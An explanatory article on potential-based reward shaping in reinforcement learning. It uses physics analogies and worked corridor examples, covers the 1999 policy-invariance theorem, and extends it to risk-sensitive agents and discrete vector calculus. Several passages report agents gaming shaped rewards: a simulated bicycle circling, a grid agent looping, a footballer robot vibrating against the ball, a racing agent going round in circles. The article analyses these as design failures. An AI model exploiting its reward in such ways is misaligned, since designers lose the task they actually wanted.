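# Potential-based reward shaping: which reward changes leave an agent's optimal behaviour unchanged

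## Conservative forces, rewards and the problem of the profitable loop

Potential-based reward shaping is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In many tasks rewards are rare, and an agent may wander for a long time before it finds one. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, but these sometimes change what the agent ends up doing. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that one family of additions leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The designer gives every state of the environment a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s', where γ is the discount factor. The result holds whatever potentials the designer picks.

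The word "potential" comes from mechanics. Gravity does the same work on a stone whichever path the stone takes between two points, so carrying a stone round a closed loop extracts no energy from gravity. Some forces lack this property, and so do some rewards, which means an agent may be able to gain reward by repeating a loop.

### Work, closed loops and potential energy

To find the work a force does on an object moving along a path, one divides the path into short steps, multiplies the length of each step by the part of the force that points along it, and adds up the results. As the steps shrink, the sum approaches the integral W = ∫ F · dr. Work is positive where the force pushes the object forward and negative where it holds the object back.

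A 2-kilogram book moves from a shelf 3 metres up to a spot on the floor across the room. Gravity pulls it down with a force of about 19.6 newtons. If the book goes straight down and then sideways, gravity does 19.6 × 3 = 58.8 joules of work on the way down and none on the sideways leg, where the force is at right angles to the motion. If the book goes down a long ramp instead, the work is again 58.8 joules, because only the vertical part of each step counts. If the book slides across a rough floor to a point 4 metres away, against a constant friction of 5 newtons, friction does −20 joules of work on the direct route. If the book overshoots by a metre and comes back, it covers 6 metres and friction does −30 joules of work, though the start and end points are the same. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Potential Energy and Conservation of Energy* uses both comparisons, in symbols, to introduce the distinction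 between conservative and non-conservative forces.

A force is conservative if the work it does between two points is the same along every path. This is equivalent to the force doing zero work around every closed loop, and also to it being minus the gradient of a potential energy U that depends only on position. In his University of Texas lecture notes, Richard Fitzpatrick briefly derives the loop condition from path independence. Reversing a path flips the sign of the work done along it. So if the force does work W₁ from one point to another along one path and W₂ along a different path, going out along the first and back along the second gives a total of W₁ − W₂, which is zero exactly when W₁ and W₂ are equal.

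The potential energy takes one more step. Fix a reference point, and let U at any other point be minus the work that the force does on the way there. For friction this defines nothing, since the answer depends on the route. For gravity it gives a single number at each point, and the force in any direction is then the rate at which U falls per metre in that direction. The argument also runs backwards. If a force is minus the gradient of some U, the small drops in U along a path add up to the total drop, and the work is U(start) − U(end) whatever happened in between. A different reference point adds the same constant to U everywhere and leaves every difference alone; as The King's University's *Conservative Vector Fields* has it, the zero level is mere convention. (So is the sign. Reward designers make Φ high where a state is good, so their Φ corresponds to −U.)

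A non-conservative force can add energy to an object moving round a closed loop, or remove it. Friction, the usual example, always removes it, so the book loses 40 joules when it slides 4 metres out and 4 metres back. That makes friction a poor guide to what goes wrong with rewards, where the problem is a loop that gains. UCF's *Conservative and Non-Conservative Forces* includes a force in the plane with components 5y and 10x, in newtons, where x and y are positions in metres. Suppose an object moves round a square with sides of one metre, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), up to (1, 1), across to (0, 1) and back down. The force does no work on the bottom and left edges, 10 joules on the right edge and −5 joules along the top. The object therefore gains 5 joules per lap, or 500 joules in a hundred laps. (Vector calculus measures this tendency to circulate with curl.) XYZ Homework's *Conservative and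 Non-Conservative Forces* gives a more familiar case, a person pushing a merry-go-round, where the total work depends on the number of turns even though every turn ends where it began.

### A corridor with three states

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each move, and the discount factor γ. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next.

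Most of what follows can be illustrated with a corridor of three states: a start A, a middle B and a goal G. From A the agent can only move to B. From B it can go back to A or on to G, which is terminal, so the episode ends there. Moves never fail. The reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other move, and γ is 0.9.

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. An agent that goes straight from A to G gets 0 and then 1, a return of 0.9. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as one reason for discounting that an agent that keeps receiving rewards in a task with no end could build up an infinite total. With γ below 1 the sum converges, and a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

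A policy is a rule for choosing actions, either one fixed action per state or a probability for each. Only B offers a choice in the corridor, so a policy there comes down to the probability of going on to G. For any policy π, *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the two quantities on which most of the theory rests:

- the state value V^π(s), the expected return from following π from state s;
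- the action value Q^π(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π after that.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at B. On heads it enters G and collects 1, and on tails it goes back to A, from which it must return to B. So V(B) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V(A), and V(A) = 0.9 × V(B). Solving these equations gives V(B) ≈ 0.84 and V(A) ≈ 0.76. Equations like these, which express a state's value in terms of the values of its successors, are called Bellman equations.

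An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to go on to G, and the optimal values are V∗(B) = 1 and V∗(A) = 0.9. The optimal action values at B are Q∗ = 1 for going on to G and Q∗ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for going back to A, since the agent can still turn round and finish two steps late. Going back by mistake therefore loses 0.19. Picking the action with the highest Q∗ in each state yields an optimal policy.

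### Rewards for progress

Three states are easy to search. If the corridor were a hundred steps long, an agent moving forwards or backwards at random would need ten thousand moves on average to first reach the goal, and every reward before then would be zero. Animal trainers met the same difficulty long ago. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues recount in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* that the psychologist B. F. Skinner could train a rat to push a lever only by rewarding any movement towards it, a practice psychologists call shaping. In *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The owner keeps changing what counts as success, and Parr doubts that designers can do the same with robots and algorithms.

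Reward shaping in reinforcement learning normally uses a fixed formula instead. The task has its own reward R, here the 1 for entering G. The designer adds a shaping term F, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state, and trains the agent on the shaped reward R + F, but still judges the result by R alone. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also distinguishes a "designed" reward for training from a "true" extrinsic reward that the final policy should maximise. The agent can't separate R from F. It maximises their sum, so if the sum favours behaviour other than the task, a better learning algorithm will only find that behaviour sooner.

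The standard example is a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, first had an agent learn to stay upright. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes that stage. At each time step the agent received the lean of the bicycle, how fast the lean was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. Its only signal was a punishment for falling over. In one run, the longest ride among the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Across forty agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could keep its balance for 1,000 seconds.

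Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, then required the agent to ride to a distant goal as well as balance. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and, in their first experiments, did not punish it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their finding that the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. This behaviour suited the rewards, because a bicycle on a circle heads towards a distant goal for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent collected a bonus on the approach and lost nothing on the retreat, so its total reward depended on the number of laps, as with the merry-go-round.

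The same thing happens in the corridor with a loop of two moves. Let F be 0.5 for every step towards the goal, from A to B or from B to G, and 0 for the step back. An agent that goes straight to the goal gets 0.5 on its first move and 1.5 on its second, so its return is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. An agent that shuttles between A and B for ever gets 0.5 on every other move. Each lap takes two steps, so the discount per lap is 0.9² = 0.81, and the return is 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.63. Because shuttling has the higher return, the optimal agent never reaches the goal.

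| Behaviour from A | Task return | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.90 | 1.85 |
| One lap (A, B, A), then G | 0.73 | 2.00 |
| Two laps, then G | 0.59 | 2.12 |
| Laps for ever | 0 | 2.63 |

The bonus has turned the order of these four behaviours upside down.

A small enough bonus can remove the incentive to loop, but the limit depends on the discount factor γ. For a bonus of size b, looping is worth b/(1 − γ²) and finishing is worth b + γ(1 + b), so with γ = 0.9 the agent prefers to finish as long as b stays below about 0.27. With γ = 0.99, a common choice for long tasks, the limit drops to about 0.02, because endless small rewards add up to more when the agent discounts less. The limit also depends on the size of the goal reward and the length of the shortest profitable loop, and in a large environment the designer may not know where the loops are. Parr says that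 balancing the scales of the rewards might work for the bicycle but is tricky in practice. Without discounting, this remedy fails altogether in some tasks. In an example of Klassen's, every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each such pair adds 1, and enough pairs will outweigh the 100 or any other finite goal reward.

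Harutyunyan and colleagues trained an agent on a 20 by 20 grid with the goal in the corner opposite the start. The agent received a positive reward for reaching the goal and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. With their discount factor of 0.99, alternating right and left forever is worth about 50, while the forty or so bonuses on a direct route are worth about 33, not counting the reward for reaching the goal. Over fifty runs of a hundred episodes each, the agent got worse at reaching the goal as training went on, because it had discovered the cycle.

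The same pattern has appeared in other tasks. Parr describes a robot footballer, rewarded for getting the ball, that "vibrates" against it and never tries to score. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that went round in circles instead of finishing the race, though in that case the fault was in the game's own scoring and nobody had added a bonus.

Randløv and Alstrøm's description of their first attempt suggests a better repair than shrinking the bonus, which is to penalize the retreat. If the step from B back to A carries a penalty of 0.5, a lap in the corridor earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05. Endless looping is then worth 0.05/0.19 = 0.26, far below the 1.85 for finishing. Without discounting, the lap would earn exactly zero, just as gravity does zero net work on the book that falls and is lifted back to its shelf. With discounting, each lap still earns a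 little because the penalty comes one step after the bonus. The corridor has only one loop to check. A designer facing thousands of states, chance events and unknown transitions needs a rule that covers every loop in advance, along with every other way a bonus could make something else worth more than completing the task.

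## Why a potential difference leaves the ranking of policies unchanged

A potential difference, F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), sets every bonus and every penalty at once, and the designer needs to know neither the transition probabilities nor where the loops are. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that any policy that is optimal for the shaped reward R + F is also optimal for the task reward R, and vice versa. (They also proved a partial converse: any other kind of shaping term may change the optimum, unless the designer can assume something more about the environment.)

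An earlier version of the 1999 theorem comes from operations research. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, Porteus (1975) sought to reduce the computation needed to solve a decision process, and studied transformations that turn it into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a result similar to the theorem, under the name "transformation method", and with further transformations that also change the transition probabilities.

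### The sum that cancels

Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the return discounts each shaping term by one more factor of γ than the term before it.

| Move | Shaping term | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |
| … | … | … |
| s_(T−1) to s_T | γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1)) | γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_(T−1)) |

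In the last column, the γΦ(s₁) of the first row cancels the −γΦ(s₁) of the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) of the second row cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) of the third, and so on down. Two pieces remain, and together they make up the boundary term:

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that the γ^T term vanishes if the trajectory never ends, because γ^T shrinks towards zero while Φ stays bounded. If the episode ends, the usual convention is to give terminal states a potential of zero, which removes the same term. In both cases the shaped return equals the task return minus Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change because it depends only on the starting state.

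The action values follow at once. Every trajectory that counts towards Q^π(s, a) starts in s and so loses Φ(s), and their average return falls by the same amount:

Q'^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s)

All the actions available in s lose the same amount, and the best of them stays the best.

Klassen sets out another proof, which looks only one step ahead. The optimal action values satisfy the Bellman equation

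Q∗(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q∗(s', a')],

where E is the average over possible next states s' and the maximum is over the next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s') inside the brackets:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s'))].

The first three terms in the brackets are now the shaped reward, so Q∗ − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q∗ − Φ must give the shaped task's optimal action values.

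The argument rests on four premises.

- The agent adds up its rewards with one fixed discount factor, the same γ that appears in F. The hand-made penalty for retreating in the corridor broke this premise. It amounted to a potential difference with γ = 1 in a task with γ = 0.9, which is why each lap still earned a little.
- The potential depends on the state alone. Otherwise the amount added on entering a state might differ from the amount subtracted on leaving it, and the rows of the table would no longer cancel.
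- No action can influence the boundary term.
- The agent maximises expected return.

The result does not depend on the transition probabilities. They affect which trajectory the agent follows, but the intermediate potentials in the sum of shaping rewards cancel on every trajectory.

### The corridor with a potential

Let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 0.5 and Φ(G) = 0.

| Move | Task reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
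|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B to G | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that goes straight to G gets 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. An agent that shuttles between A and B forever gets 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0 on each lap, and so 0 in total. Both returns are the same as without shaping, because the shift is zero when Φ(A) = 0.

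The agent loses 0.5 whenever it leaves B, even if it enters the goal, so the penalty doesn't affect which of the two exits is better. Going on to G is now worth 0.5 from B, and going back is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.31, so the gap is still 0.19.

A foolish potential does no harm to the optimum either. If Φ(B) = −100, the agent loses 90 on entering B and collects 100 on leaving it. Going straight to the goal gives −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9, and a lap gives −90 + 0.9 × 100 = 0. (What such numbers do to an agent that is still learning is another matter.)

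With discounting, a closed loop can earn shaping reward, but the theorem rules out that looping raises the total. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes this point in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, correcting the claim, sometimes given as a summary of the theorem, that a closed loop earns no shaping reward. Suppose Φ(B) = −0.5 and the agent starts from B. A lap to A and back earns 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.095 in shaping reward, while going straight to G earns 0.5. If the agent does a lap first, it collects 0.095 and then the same 0.5 two steps late, discounted to 0.405, so its total is still 0.5.

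### How much of the ranking survives

The sum cancels on every trajectory, whether or not the policy is optimal, so the result is stronger than the theorem requires. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, list the consequences: the return of a trajectory falls by the potential of its first state, the value of every state under every policy falls by that state's potential, and the expected return of every policy falls by the average potential of the start states. Because this last amount is the same for all policies, a potential difference preserves the policy ordering, which is the ranking of all policies by expected return. Skalse and Abate (2024) state this explicitly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

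Preserving the whole ranking matters in practice because, as Skalse and colleagues observe, reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy. If a shaping term preserved only the optimum, a policy that was nearly optimal for the shaped reward could be terrible at the task. Potential differences prevent this because they also preserve the differences in value between policies. The agent that tosses a coin at B has a value of about 0.84 there, compared with an optimal value of 1. With Φ(B) = 0.5, the two values become about 0.34 and 0.5, so the difference is still about 0.16.

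Shaping also preserves the behaviour of some agents that do not try to be optimal. A Boltzmann-rational policy, a common model of imperfect choice, picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with its advantage, Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s). Shaping lowers both Q∗(s, a) and V∗(s) by Φ(s), so the advantages and the probabilities do not change. Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for agents that receive a bonus for keeping their choices random.

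*Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual criterion, expected return, as risk-neutral, and warns that Bellman's principle generally fails under risk-sensitive criteria, so part of an optimal plan may not itself be optimal. The one-step proof then no longer applies, although the cancelling sum does because it concerns the returns themselves. Whether the ranking of policies changes depends on how the agent's criterion responds to subtracting the same constant from every return.

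Suppose a start state S has two actions, each of which ends the episode. The safe action gives a reward of 1, and the gamble gives 0 or 2.5 with equal probability. Setting Φ(S) = 0.5 lowers every return by 0.5.

| Criterion | Safe, gamble (no shaping) | Safe, gamble (Φ(S) = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1, 1.25 | 0.5, 0.75 |
| Average of the worst half of episodes | 1, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Chance of a return above 0.8 | 100%, 50% | 0%, 50% |

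The middle row is an example of conditional value at risk, a standard risk measure that *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) defines as the expected return among outcomes at or below a chosen quantile. A cautious agent that maximises it takes the safe action with or without shaping. Shaping lowers every return by 0.5, so the quantile and the average of the returns at or below it also fall by 0.5, and the ranking can't change.

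The agent in the bottom row aims only to clear a fixed threshold of 0.8, and shaping reverses its choice. The safe action always cleared the threshold before shaping but never does afterwards, so the agent gambles. The designer could fix this by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but would have to know that the agent has one.

Under some forms of risk aversion, unlike conditional value at risk, adding a constant to every return can change which action an agent prefers. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square root of its return prefers the safe action without shaping, because the expected square root is 1 for the safe action and 0.79 for the gamble. A potential of −10 at the start state adds 10 to every return, and the agent then prefers the gamble, by 3.35 to 3.32. It switches because it is less cautious when it is wealthier, and the added 10 has the same effect as extra wealth.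 An agent whose caution does not depend on its wealth would not switch.

Even under conditional value at risk, shaping can change the ranking of policies if episodes begin in different states. Suppose half of all episodes begin in S and the other half in a state E, where the agent receives 3 whatever it does. Without shaping, the worst half of episodes are those that begin in S. Their average is 1 if the agent plays safe and 1.25 if it gambles, so the cautious agent gambles. Now let Φ(E) = 2 and Φ(S) = 0. Every episode from E is then worth 1. If the agent plays safe, all episodes are worth 1, so the worst half averages 1. If it gambles, a quarter of all episodes are worth 0, the rest of the worst half are worth 1, and the average is 0.5. The agent now plays safe. Gambling still has the higher expected return, 1.125 to 1, but the potentials have changed which episodes are in the worst half.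 Skalse and colleagues give the condition that rules this out, which is that Φ has the same value at every start state. Shaping shifts the return of every trajectory by the same constant only if that condition holds.

### The best potential is the answer

The theorem allows any potential, so it offers no advice on which to choose. One choice stands out, namely Φ = V∗, the optimal value of each state. The expected shaped reward for taking action a in state s is then

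E[R + γV∗(s')] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s).

This shaped reward is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. In the corridor, V∗(A) = 0.9, V∗(B) = 1 and V∗(G) = 0. Moving from A to B gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, moving from B to G gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and moving back from B to A gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The full penalty for turning back comes on that move, so the agent can find the optimal policy by looking one step ahead. When outcomes are random, these results hold only on average, because a good action with an unlucky outcome can still give a negative reward. *Reward Shaping* calls it "remarkable" that the shaped value function is zero everywhere.

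A designer who knew V∗ would not need to train anything, but the calculation provides a target to approximate. Course notes from MIT (2022) suggest that a reasonable guess at V∗ is enough, such as assuming that states closer to the goal are worth more.

The experiments of the 1999 paper, as Klassen describes them, follow this advice. The first task was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move in any of the four compass directions. An attempt succeeded with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent moved in a random direction. Every step cost 1, with no discounting, so the best policy was the quickest. Away from the walls the random moves tend to cancel out, and an attempt to approach the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress. From a square eight steps away the trip should therefore take about ten moves. The potential was the negative of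 this estimate:

Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal in steps)/0.8.

A step closer to the goal raises Φ₀ by 1.25. An attempt to approach the goal therefore brings an average shaped reward of −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0, and an attempt to move away brings −1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = −2. V∗ itself would give nearly the same pattern. Ng, Harada and Russell compared learning under this potential with learning under half of it, a deliberately poor estimate of V∗, and with learning without shaping. Under half the potential, the two averages are −0.5 and −1.5, so approaching the goal still earns more than moving away, but the difference is half as large.

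In the second task the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Its position alone no longer determined what it should do next, so the state also recorded how many flags it had. The potential needed this record too, since a potential must be a function of state. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly, and n is the number of flags collected, the potential was

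Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The formula divides the task into five equal legs and places the agent halfway along the current one. The potential starts at −0.9t, rises to −0.7t at the first flag and reaches −0.1t at the fourth. It is flat between flags, so the agent gets a shaping reward at each flag but no guidance toward the next. A second potential, Φ₁, was a more finely tuned estimate of the same kind.

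Ng, Harada and Russell report "substantial reductions in learning time" from potentials based on distance and on subgoals. But both tasks were small, and a few lines of arithmetic gave a fair estimate of V∗. The theorem does not guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma writes that results like it concern safety and do not establish that shaping is beneficial.

### A safety penalty with no effect

"Safety" here means only that a shaping term leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Jenner and colleagues require an optimality-preserving term to do this for any reward function it is added to, including those that favour the wrong behaviour. In the racing game whose own scoring was at fault, no potential difference could have made finishing the race the better policy.

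A penalty added as a potential difference also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Suppose a cleaning robot earns more reward overall by taking a short cut that breaks a vase. The designer gives every state with a broken vase a potential of −10 and every other state a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9.

- Breaking the vase costs the robot 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9.
- Every later step with the vase broken pays 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and this income, which starts one step later and never ends, is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

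Later shaping rewards cancel the penalty in full, so the robot still breaks the vase. If the episode ends early, the final move into a terminal state with potential zero cancels whatever remains of the penalty. To stop the robot, the designer needs a penalty that changes the optimal policy, which a potential difference cannot do.

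## Rewards as a discrete vector field, and where the analogy stops

A designer often starts with a bonus that seems sensible, then needs to know whether any potential would produce it and, if not, whether it could still leave optimal behaviour unchanged. Physicists use vector calculus to determine whether a force comes from a potential. Jenner and colleagues built a version of vector calculus for decision processes, in which a potential difference is the gradient of the potential and the return takes the place of work. Most of the theorems about conservative forces carry over, though several need new conditions, and some intuitions from mechanics fail.

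### A gradient with a discount factor

Mathematicians already had a calculus for graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. *Discrete Spoilers* (Diaz-Diaz, 2026) introduces it with a group of friends who disagree about a film. Each friend's opinion is a number, and the gradient along the edge between two friends is the difference between their numbers. The gradient turns a function on points into a function on edges.

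Jenner and colleagues apply this to what they call a transition graph. The states are the points, the possible moves are edges with a direction, and each edge carries the name of the action that produces the move. A potential gives a number to each state and a reward gives a number to each move. The gradient of a potential is

(grad Φ)(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

which is the shaping term of the 1999 theorem. With γ = 1 it becomes the ordinary difference on a graph.

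Every state must have at least one move out of it, so a terminal state gets a move to itself. In the corridor, this adds a move from G to G with a reward of 0. A potential difference can match that reward only if 0.9Φ(G) − Φ(G) = 0, so Φ(G) must be zero. The usual convention that terminal states have zero potential therefore follows from treating the end of an episode as a move that repeats forever with no reward.

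Diaz-Diaz writes the gradient as a matrix with one row for each edge. Each row has −1 in the column for the edge's start point and 1 in the column for its end point. Discounting changes the 1 to γ. With γ = 0.9, the corridor's matrix is:

| Move | Φ(A) | Φ(B) | Φ(G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B to A | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B to G | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| G to G | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

The shaping term for a move is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the potential at the head of its column.

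The rewards for the moves out of a state form a list of numbers, or a vector. At B, for instance, the task reward is 0 for going back and 1 for going on. A reward function therefore assigns a vector to every state, much as a force field assigns one to every point in space. The resemblance is loose, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge, because reversing a path flips the sign of the work a force does along it, while the reward for going from B to A need not be minus the reward for going from A to B. *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs* (Lim, 2015) sets out ordinary graph calculus, in which the two numbers must be opposites. Discounting breaks this rule even for potential differences. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 0.5, the shaping term is 0.45 from A to B and −0.5 from B to A.

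The return is the counterpart of the work integral, but it adds up differently. If gravity does 10 joules of work on one stretch of a path and 5 on the next, it does 15 in all. In the return, a stretch of trajectory that comes after n earlier steps counts only γ^n times as much as it would at the start.

### Recovering the potential from the returns

The work done by a conservative force depends only on the end points of the path, but a trajectory in an unending task has no final point. Jenner and colleagues therefore call a reward conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. Their version for finite trajectories compares only those with the same start, end and number of steps. The number of steps matters because discounting shrinks the boundary term when the agent arrives later. With the potentials above, going from A to B in one step earns 0.45 in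 shaping reward, while going from A to B, back to A and to B again earns 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36.

The cancelling sum shows that the gradient of any bounded potential is conservative, since every infinite trajectory from s has a shaping return of −Φ(s). Jenner and colleagues prove the reverse by using this equation to define the potential. Suppose F is conservative. For each state s, let Φ(s) be minus the return from s, which is a single number because every trajectory from s has the same return. Now take any move from s to s'. One of the trajectories from s begins with this move and then continues from s', so

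−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') + γ × (−Φ(s')).

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so F is a potential difference. If no reward exceeds C in magnitude, no return can exceed C/(1 − γ) in magnitude, and the potential has the same bound. With γ = 0.9, the potential's magnitude is at most 10C.

The requirement that Φ be bounded matters when there are infinitely many states. Jenner and colleagues describe an endless road that splits at its starting point into two branches that never meet. Suppose each step along the left branch earns 1, each step along the right earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The left branch is then worth 10 and the right is worth nothing, so this reward changes what an agent should do. Yet it is still a potential difference, with Φ = 0 at the fork and along the right branch, and Φ = 10 × (0.9^(−n) − 1) after n steps along the left. This potential rises from 1.11 after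 one step to about 1,930 after fifty. It grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the γ^T term in the boundary term approaches 10 instead of vanishing. This can't happen with finitely many states, because the potential is then always bounded.

Potential energy depends on a choice of reference point, because adding a constant to it changes no force. For rewards, summing the discounted shaping terms forward from each state recovers the potential without a reference point, because discounting shrinks the contribution of distant terms toward zero. The shaping terms therefore determine a unique bounded potential when γ is below 1. Adding a constant c to every potential changes each shaping term by −(1 − γ)c.

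### Why no other shaping term is always safe

Conservative rewards are safe in every task because they shift the return of all trajectories from a given state by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that no other rewards are safe for a designer who knows nothing about the environment. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, states that if F is not a potential difference, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward R, no policy optimal for R + F is optimal for R.

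Ng, Harada and Russell assumed that any action might lead from any state to any other. Most designers know more than this. Someone building a robot that moves on a grid may not know where the walls are, but does know that the robot can't jump across the room. This knowledge might have made more shaping terms safe, because a bonus might do harm only in environments that allow such jumps.

Jenner and colleagues proved that it does not, provided that the graph has distinguishing actions. A graph has them if, whenever the agent could move from s to either of two states, two different actions could produce the two moves. Some environment that fits the graph then lets the agent choose between the moves. The designer can delete every edge known to be impossible, such as the jumps across the room, and can keep edges that might not exist in the real environment, such as those a wall may block.

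The proof uses the freedom to pick both the task and the environment.

1. Let the task reward be zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so if F is safe, every policy must also be optimal when F is the only reward.
2. Suppose two actions could both take the agent from s to s', with different values of F. In an environment where both actions do so with certainty, choosing the one with the lower F is a mistake, which contradicts the previous step. F therefore can't depend on the action.
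3. Take two infinite trajectories from the same state, and choose an environment in which the agent can follow either with certainty. If one action would have to produce two different moves, a distinguishing action can take over one of them, and this leaves the returns unchanged because F doesn't depend on the action. Every action is optimal, so each step satisfies V∗(s) = F + γV∗(s'). Applying this equation again and again along either trajectory shows that its return is V∗ of the starting state. The two returns are equal, so F is conservative.

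A state with a single action that leads left or right by chance shows why the condition is needed. A bonus for ending up on the left need not be conservative, but it does not change the optimal behaviour because the agent has no choice to make.

Both versions of the theorem concern shaping terms that must be safe for every task reward. In the corridor, each action has only one possible result, so the graph fully specifies the environment, but potential differences are still the only terms that are safe for every task. More terms become safe once the designer also fixes the task reward. Suppose that every step towards the goal earns a bonus of 0.2, and the step back earns nothing. At B, going on to G is worth 1.2, while going back to A and then finishing is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1.2 = 1.15, so going on is still optimal. This bonus is not a potential difference, and it would change the optimal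 behaviour if the goal were worth 0.1 instead of 1. Going on would then be worth 0.3, while turning back and shuttling between A and B forever would be worth 0.95. Skalse and colleagues characterise all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of one known task in one known environment, and potential differences are only some of them.

### Loops under discounting

Parr motivates potentials with the rule that, in tasks without discounting, the shaping terms around every closed loop must add up to zero. This is the loop test for a conservative force. With discounting, a potential difference can fail this test, as the lap from B in the previous section showed. For a lap that loses reward, let Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(G) = 0 in the corridor. The shaping term is then 0.8 from A to B, −1.1 from B to A and −2 from B to G. A lap from A earns 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.1 = −0.19, but the returns still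 agree.

| Behaviour from A | Shaping return |
|---|---|
| Straight to G | 0.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1 |
| One lap, then G | −0.19 + 0.81 × (−1) = −1 |
| Laps for ever | −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1 |

All three equal −Φ(A). The agent earns −0.38 for the same lap if it starts from B, because the total discounted shaping reward for a loop of k steps from a state s is −(1 − γ^k)Φ(s), which depends on s. By contrast, a force does the same work around a loop wherever the object starts.

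If the discounted sum of F around every loop had to be zero from every starting point, F would have to be zero on every transition in those loops. Going round a loop forever would give a return of zero from each of its states, so the reward for each move between them would also have to be zero.

Discounting also makes some rewards conservative even though they look non-conservative. Lim gives the example of four states in a ring, with a flow of 2 along every edge in the same direction. Without discounting, no potential can produce this flow, because each state's potential would have to be 2 higher than the previous state's, and adding the four equations around the ring gives 0 = 8.

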